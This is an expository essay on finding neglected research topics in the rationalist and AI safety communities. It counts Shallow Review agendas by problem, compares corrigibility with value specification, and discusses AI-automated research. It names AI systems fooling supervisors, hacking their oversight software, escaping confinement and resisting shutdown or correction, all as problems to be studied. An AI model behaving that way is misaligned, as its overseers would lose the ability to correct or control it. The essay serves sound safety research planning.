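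People acted on the results, so someone who reported not loving their partner might end the relationship even if they had only been irritated that day. No outsider could repeat the measurement, and a member who distrusted it could only check it by introspecting again. The researchers came to believe that mental processes could pass between people through subtle expressions, and called these processes "demons". The term began as a metaphor, but many came to take it literally. Some groups held debugging sessions that lasted six hours or more, and trainers who broke others down had panic attacks from their own sessions. Leverage eventually split into factions that fought each other with occult rituals.

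Brennan gives several explanations for groups like this one and the Zizians. The Sequences give the impression that better thinking can solve any problem, which appeals most to people in serious trouble, who also find it hardest to leave. Rationalists admire people who act on unusual conclusions, which makes a wrong conclusion more harmful. Many distrust conventional experts but still want guidance. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, told Brennan, "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities." People who think human extinction is at stake may also accept almost any personal sacrifice.

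Brennan's most useful explanation for judging research is that groups did worse when they spent their days analysing each other's minds. Leverage's teams with practical goals, such as one that helped launch a cryptocurrency, stayed healthier. CFAR also experimented with psychology, but it mostly tried new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each. Brennan interviewed ten people and is a rationalist with personal ties to some of them. This gave Brennan unusual access but may also have affected the account. The article has no figures on how often similar groups form elsewhere, so it can't show that rationalists are especially prone to them.

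Balsa handled a much smaller failure very differently. In the fundraising letter Zvi published, Jennifer Chen, who runs Balsa, listed roughly $60,000 in academic grants under "Mistakes". The grants had produced no results, though she thought they still might. The sum is more than half of what Balsa raises in a typical year. She explained that Balsa had overvalued peer-reviewed papers, and that economics students at prestigious universities have so many options that one more source of money hardly affects what they study.

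Balsa now does more of its research itself. This gives it more control over the work but removes the independent check that academics might have provided, so readers of its future estimates will need to look for critics elsewhere. They can at least check whether either team from the failed grants ever publishes.

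## Identifying neglected topics

Surveys of research list what people are working on, so they are a poor guide to what nobody is working on. The way to find a neglected topic is to start from the problems instead:

1. Write the full list of problems before looking at who works on them. Merge several people's lists, because everyone remembers their own specialty best.
2. Count the people and papers on each problem.
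3. Ask why a count is low.
4. Look for the same work under other names.
5. Test the apparent gap on someone in the field. Ask who has tried the problem, why they stopped, and what they would do with one more full-time researcher.

The first step matters because a list compiled from existing research cannot include problems that nobody has researched. Lists also reflect what their writers know. The researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley who wrote *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) expected the taxonomy to favour the areas they knew best and to omit some important topics by accident.

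People most often skip the third step. A low count makes extra work more valuable only if the problem is important and the work would help. Sometimes it wouldn't help much because the research is largely finished. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the science of preventing AI-made images of child abuse as comparatively mature, and attributes the remaining harm mostly to companies that haven't adopted the methods. An additional regulator would therefore probably achieve more in this area than an additional researcher.

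In other cases people want to help but can't find anything to do. Around 2011, LessWrong users discussed why so few of them worked on the theory of rationality. One said the field had too few tools for generating problems that a graduate student could take on, so most people expected to fail and couldn't even picture success. Another was considering a post called "Drowning in Rationality Problems" but feared that a long list would discourage people. A third said that lists didn't motivate them, but a single concrete puzzle could keep them working for 15 hours.

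### The Shallow Review's counts by problem

The 2025 Shallow Review is useful for practising the procedure because it sorts research by problem as well as by agenda. The list of problems is from a 2023 post by David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad. For each agenda, the reviewers guessed which of the 13 problems it would affect if it succeeded. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety gives the totals:

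| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligence could fool its human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence could hack the software that supervises it | 13 |
| Almost any goal gives an AI reasons to protect itself and gain resources | 8 |
| A confined AI might escape | 8 |
| An AI has reasons to resist correction | 6 |
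| The transition to powerful AI should be fair | 4 |
| People may be unable to bargain with a superintelligence as equals | 3 |
| An AI with a humanlike mind isn't necessarily safe | 3 |
| Someone else may deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| Preventing a catastrophe may itself require dangerous AI abilities | 1 |
| The plans that would prevent one may be too complex for people to check | 0 |

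Some of the low numbers are easy to explain. Only three agendas address the danger that someone else will deploy an unsafe superintelligence first, but the review excludes policy work such as MIRI's draft treaty, which is almost entirely about that danger. The zero in the last row is also misleading. Debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, is meant to help people check work that is too hard for them to assess directly. The reviewers linked it to the danger that an AI will fool its supervisors, but it would also help with incomprehensible plans.

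### Is correction neglected?

There are 24 agendas on specifying human values, compared with six on corrigibility, which means making an AI accept correction. The six are agent foundations, tiling agents, formal theories of how powerful AI will behave, a miscellaneous category called "other corrigibility", and two agendas that align AI with human practices and institutions instead of a fixed set of goals.

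Having six agendas against 24 doesn't prove neglect, partly because agendas differ so much in size. The 24 include Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of agents and sparse coding, which breaks a neural network's internal activity into recognisable concepts. Arb Research estimates that three people work full-time on Kosoy's theory and 50 to 100 on sparse coding.

An agenda can also address several problems. Four of the six corrigibility agendas are also among the 24 about values, so only two address correction but not values. One way to allow for this overlap is to divide each agenda's staff equally among the problems it addresses. The table uses the review's staff estimates, which cover 19 of the 24 values agendas and five of the six corrigibility agendas.

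| | Specifying values | Accepting correction |
|---|---|---|
| Agendas | 24 | 6 |
| Publications listed, including repeats | 239 | 54 |
| Full-time workers, counting each agenda in full | 335–953 | 13–45 |
| Full-time workers, dividing each agenda among its problems | 167–477 | 3–16 |

The gap in staff is more than 20 to one, much wider than the gap in agendas. But the figure for values includes many people who wouldn't say they work on values. Five of the 24 agendas are about understanding how neural networks work internally, and they account for 160 to 390 of the workers. Without them, the total for values falls to 175 to 563.

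The figure for correction probably leaves people out, some of whom can be found by searching under other names. Researchers at Palisade Research and Google DeepMind have tested whether language models resist being shut down, which is an experimental approach to the same problem. The reviewers put Palisade's paper under attacks on current models and under a category of miscellaneous tests, and linked neither category to correction. Researchers on another small agenda study how people learn traits such as trust and corrigibility, in the hope of teaching them to AI. The reviewers linked it only to the problem of goals that don't carry over to new situations.

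The search can also lower a count. At least three of the nine publications under "other corrigibility" are about cryptography and hidden backdoors in neural networks, and are at most indirectly relevant to whether an AI lets people correct it.

Company work is the largest unknown. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people, mostly at AI companies, adjust models' behaviour during and after training, and links none of this work to any of the 13 problems. The reviewers used only public information. Suppose that 5% of those 500 people work on getting models to accept correction, and that everyone who runs the miscellaneous tests (at most 50) does so too. The highest estimate for correction would then be

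45 + 25 + 50 = 120

which is still below 175, the lowest estimate for values without the five agendas on neural networks. Correction therefore probably does get less work, but nobody can tell from these numbers whether the true ratio is two to one or 20 to one.

Asking someone in the field can narrow an estimate of how many people work on a topic. In 2024, technicalities and colleagues estimated that one to ten people worked full-time on Alex Altair's agent foundations research. Altair replied in a comment that the average for the year was two. He also rejected one of the problems they had linked to his work, and said he aimed to understand most of the others better, not to solve them. *Methodology* cautions that the omission of a paper or researcher isn't strong evidence about their relevance, which is another reason to ask.

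People inside a field have their own bias, since few researchers think their subject gets too much money. Asking someone who left is also useful, because they can say whether the field is short of people or short of ideas.

### Comparison with the Singapore priorities

Unlike the counts, a list of priorities gives an opinion about which topics are important. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, gives specification its own section. That section reports that failures to specify good behaviour have already hurt people, for example when chatbots encouraged vulnerable users' delusions. The contributors also see fundamental limits to specification, even when an AI serves only one person, because people's preferences can be incomplete or change under influence.

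Correction has no such section. Shutdown resistance appears alongside self-replication as something to measure when assessing loss-of-control risk. The ability to step in while an AI agent is running comes under the topic of control, and "interruptibility" is one of ten principles in a companion report on agents. Measuring whether a model resists shutdown is different from working out how to build one that has no reason to resist, which is the question Soares and Fallenstein posed in 2014.

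The contributors do treat the general danger as urgent, since one of their three main research priorities is AI that evades oversight or undermines control. A problem that many experts call urgent and few people seem to work on is a better candidate than one that only has a low count. Correction may also be unusually important, because people could repair a mistake in an AI's values if the AI let them. The best counterargument is that MIRI worked on corrigibility for years and found mostly obstacles, so the low count may partly reflect how hard the problem is.

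### How AI changes the count

These counts cover only people, but AI systems now do some of the research. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reported that three of the manuscripts had a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them, with very little human effort per problem. Some of those problems had presumably been neglected for decades.

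AI has made similar progress on alignment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

A topic that looks neglected today may therefore be crowded in a year. Suppose ten people work on a clearly stated problem and 40 on a vague one. One more person adds 10% to the effort on the first and 2.5% to the effort on the second, so the first looks more neglected. Then AI agents start to do the work of 100 researchers on the clear problem and five on the vague one. One more person now adds

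clear problem: 1 / 110 = 0.9%

vague problem: 1 / 45 = 2.2%

and the order has reversed, although no human researcher has moved. Someone choosing a topic for the next few years should try to estimate the second pair of numbers, which is harder than counting names on a website.

### Whether vague problems are now the neglected ones

It may make sense for people to leave clearly stated problems to AI and work on the vague ones. The best evidence for this is that AI has succeeded on problems where it could measure its progress. Each of Chen Yueh-Han's ten failures came with a measurement, so an agent could try a method, check the score and try again. Nobody can do this with the question "What would it mean for an AI to share our values?" In Baig and colleagues' test of judgement, where the models had no score to check against, the best one barely beat guessing.

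Human researchers faced the same limit long before AI did. In the LessWrong discussion from around 2011, a user described reducing two problems in decision theory to short questions in standard mathematical terms and posting them on MathOverflow, a site where mathematicians answer each other's questions. Strangers solved both within an hour. But the user found it very slow and difficult to state problems in this form, and said the staff of Yudkowsky's institute weren't much faster. AI models can now fill the same role as those strangers, and they can take 4,000 questions at once.

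There are several reasons to be careful with the conclusion, though. AI made no reported progress on about 91% of the mathematics problems, so clear problems haven't run out. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues used small models, and the same methods may not work on the most capable ones. AI can also help with vague problems, as it has helped Abram Demski. For example, it could propose 50 definitions for a person to reject.

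Some clear problems also take a long time to solve, however good the reasoning. An AI can design a trial of a teaching method in minutes, but the trial still needs hundreds of people and perhaps a year to run.

The most important objection is that a topic's vagueness suggests few people are working on it, but doesn't suggest that work on it would succeed. Some questions stay vague because they have no good answer, or because they are several questions under one name. Someone could spend a career on such a question and it would still look neglected.

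A weaker version of the conclusion still holds. Turning a vague problem into a clear one has become more valuable, because AI may then solve it quickly. When Garrabrant and colleagues found a criterion for logical induction, they still had to prove its consequences themselves. Someone who found a comparable criterion for corrigibility today could have AI do much of that work. The best topics are therefore likely to be vague ones that someone has a plausible idea of how to make precise.

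### Measuring reasoning skill

The community has spent 17 years trying to reason better and still has no standard way to tell whether anyone does. The subject is much less neglected in other fields, which study it under other names. Psychologists have tests of reasoning errors, and forecasting researchers have the Brier score. But neither group has produced a test that shows whether training improves people's decisions about work, money or health, and that people can't pass just by learning which answers the teacher likes.

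Arithmetic explains part of the gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the usual level of significance, a trial with two equal groups needs about 16 / d² people in each. For an effect of 0.2, that is

16 / 0.2² = 400 people per group, or 800 in total

CFAR has had about 1,800 participants in total. No single workshop has enough people to detect an effect this small, and detecting even an effect of 0.5 would take 128. Several organisations would have to agree on a test and pool their results, which is more a coordination problem than a theoretical one.

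This is the strongest of the candidates considered here. The question is clear, a first version would be cheap, and AI can write questions that nobody has seen before. AI is also unlikely to displace people working on this soon, because the slow part is following human participants over time. The main risk is that reasoning is a collection of weakly related skills, in which case a single measure may predict very little about anyone's life.

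### Group decision-making

In the 2019 discussion of open problems, the participant who put group reasoning first admitted having no good idea how to tackle it. This participant had looked for earlier work, but the most promising find, a book on group psychology and political theory, turned out to be useless. Another participant noted that the community had taken years to replace its ageing forum, although about half its members could program, and suspected that rationalists were too individualistic to coordinate well.

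These are good reasons to think the community is bad at group decisions, but weak evidence that nobody studies them. Economists have a large body of theory on voting, auctions and bargaining, and organisational psychologists study how teams go wrong. The Good Judgment Project found that teamwork improved forecasts more than training did. Even the Shallow Review includes a research agenda on how AI should take account of many people's values at once, with an estimated five to 15 full-time workers. The 2019 user had stopped at the fourth step of the procedure, after trying too few names.

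A narrower topic that does seem neglected is how a small group can keep its beliefs accurate when its members share friends, houses and funders. Leverage Research is an example of how badly a group can fail at this. Most of what economists know about voting doesn't help someone who is afraid of losing their flat if they give an honest opinion.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders put numbers on grants both before and after discussing them, which gives the community unusually good material for studying groupthink. If a researcher could get these numbers and have independent people rate the projects three years later, they could see whether discussion had made the recommenders' judgments more accurate or only more similar. The ratings would be subjective, but the study would still be more useful than another essay on groupthink. Lightcone Commons, which plans to hold a round every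 three months, could supply a larger sample.

### How to make philosophical progress

Many of the community's problems are philosophical, including what a rational agent should do in Newcomb's problem and how much weight to give other people's interests. A more basic question is how to make progress on such problems. One participant in the 2019 discussion listed this question as unsolved and remarked that new problems had been appearing much faster than solutions.

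AI has strengthened the case that this topic is important. People already ask chatbots moral questions, and may eventually rely on AI to decide what a good future would be. Mathematicians can check an AI's proof by machine, but nobody has an equivalent way to check an argument about population ethics, so a persuasive wrong answer could spread unnoticed.

Very few people seem to work directly on training AI to do philosophy well. The topic has no entry in the 2025 Shallow Review. The closest item there is a single post, which Arb Research lists under agent foundations, about which foundational topics an aligned AI should settle before anyone makes irreversible decisions. Academic philosophers do study their own methods, and the journal *Metaphilosophy* has existed since 1970, but they mostly ask what philosophy is and whether intuitions count as evidence, and seldom ask how to train a machine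 to do philosophy.

This is probably the most neglected of the four topics and the hardest to make progress on. A researcher might work on it for five years and have no way to show that the time was useful, which is one reason so few people try.

One could start by studying past successes, such as logical induction. A historian could collect 30 of them, along with 30 puzzles that people worked on just as hard but did not solve, and compare how people approached the two groups. The project would be modest and its result uncertain, but a graduate student could do it.

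### Agent foundations

Agent foundations, which lost MIRI's support in 2024, has the best-documented shortage of people. The 2025 Shallow Review names eight researchers in its main entry on the topic and doesn't estimate how many work full-time. Seven neighbouring theory agendas, including the Alignment Research Center's, have 13 to 63 full-time workers in total, while sparse coding alone has 50 to 100.

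Related work continues under other names, as the fourth step would predict. *Learning Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, invites work on how training shapes what a model does in new situations. This overlaps with the old worry that a trained AI will acquire a goal of its own, but it starts from real training methods instead of an ideal agent. Marcus Hutter and other academics study ideal agents without depending on the community's funders. A count of only the people who describe their work as "agent foundations" would miss most of this.

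The count is also low partly because people examined the work and decided against it. Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted it, and MIRI's own leaders eventually lost hope in it. Few topics have been rejected by people who understood them so well, and their judgment should count for more than the opinion of someone who has never looked at the work.

AI has since strengthened the argument in one way and weakened it in another. It has made proofs easier to produce, so a small group with a good definition can get much further than MIRI could in 2016. But the work may need decades, and many forecasters expect AI to overtake human researchers within a few years. If they are right, the theory will be useful mainly if people can use it to tell automated researchers what to look for, or if governments agree to the kind of halt that MIRI wants.

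Before joining the field, a newcomer could ask Demski which problem he would give to another full-time person. They could also ask a sceptic such as David Matolcsi, who has criticised both Kosoy's programme and the Alignment Research Center's, what result would change his mind. If both answers describe the same piece of work, that work is a good place to start.
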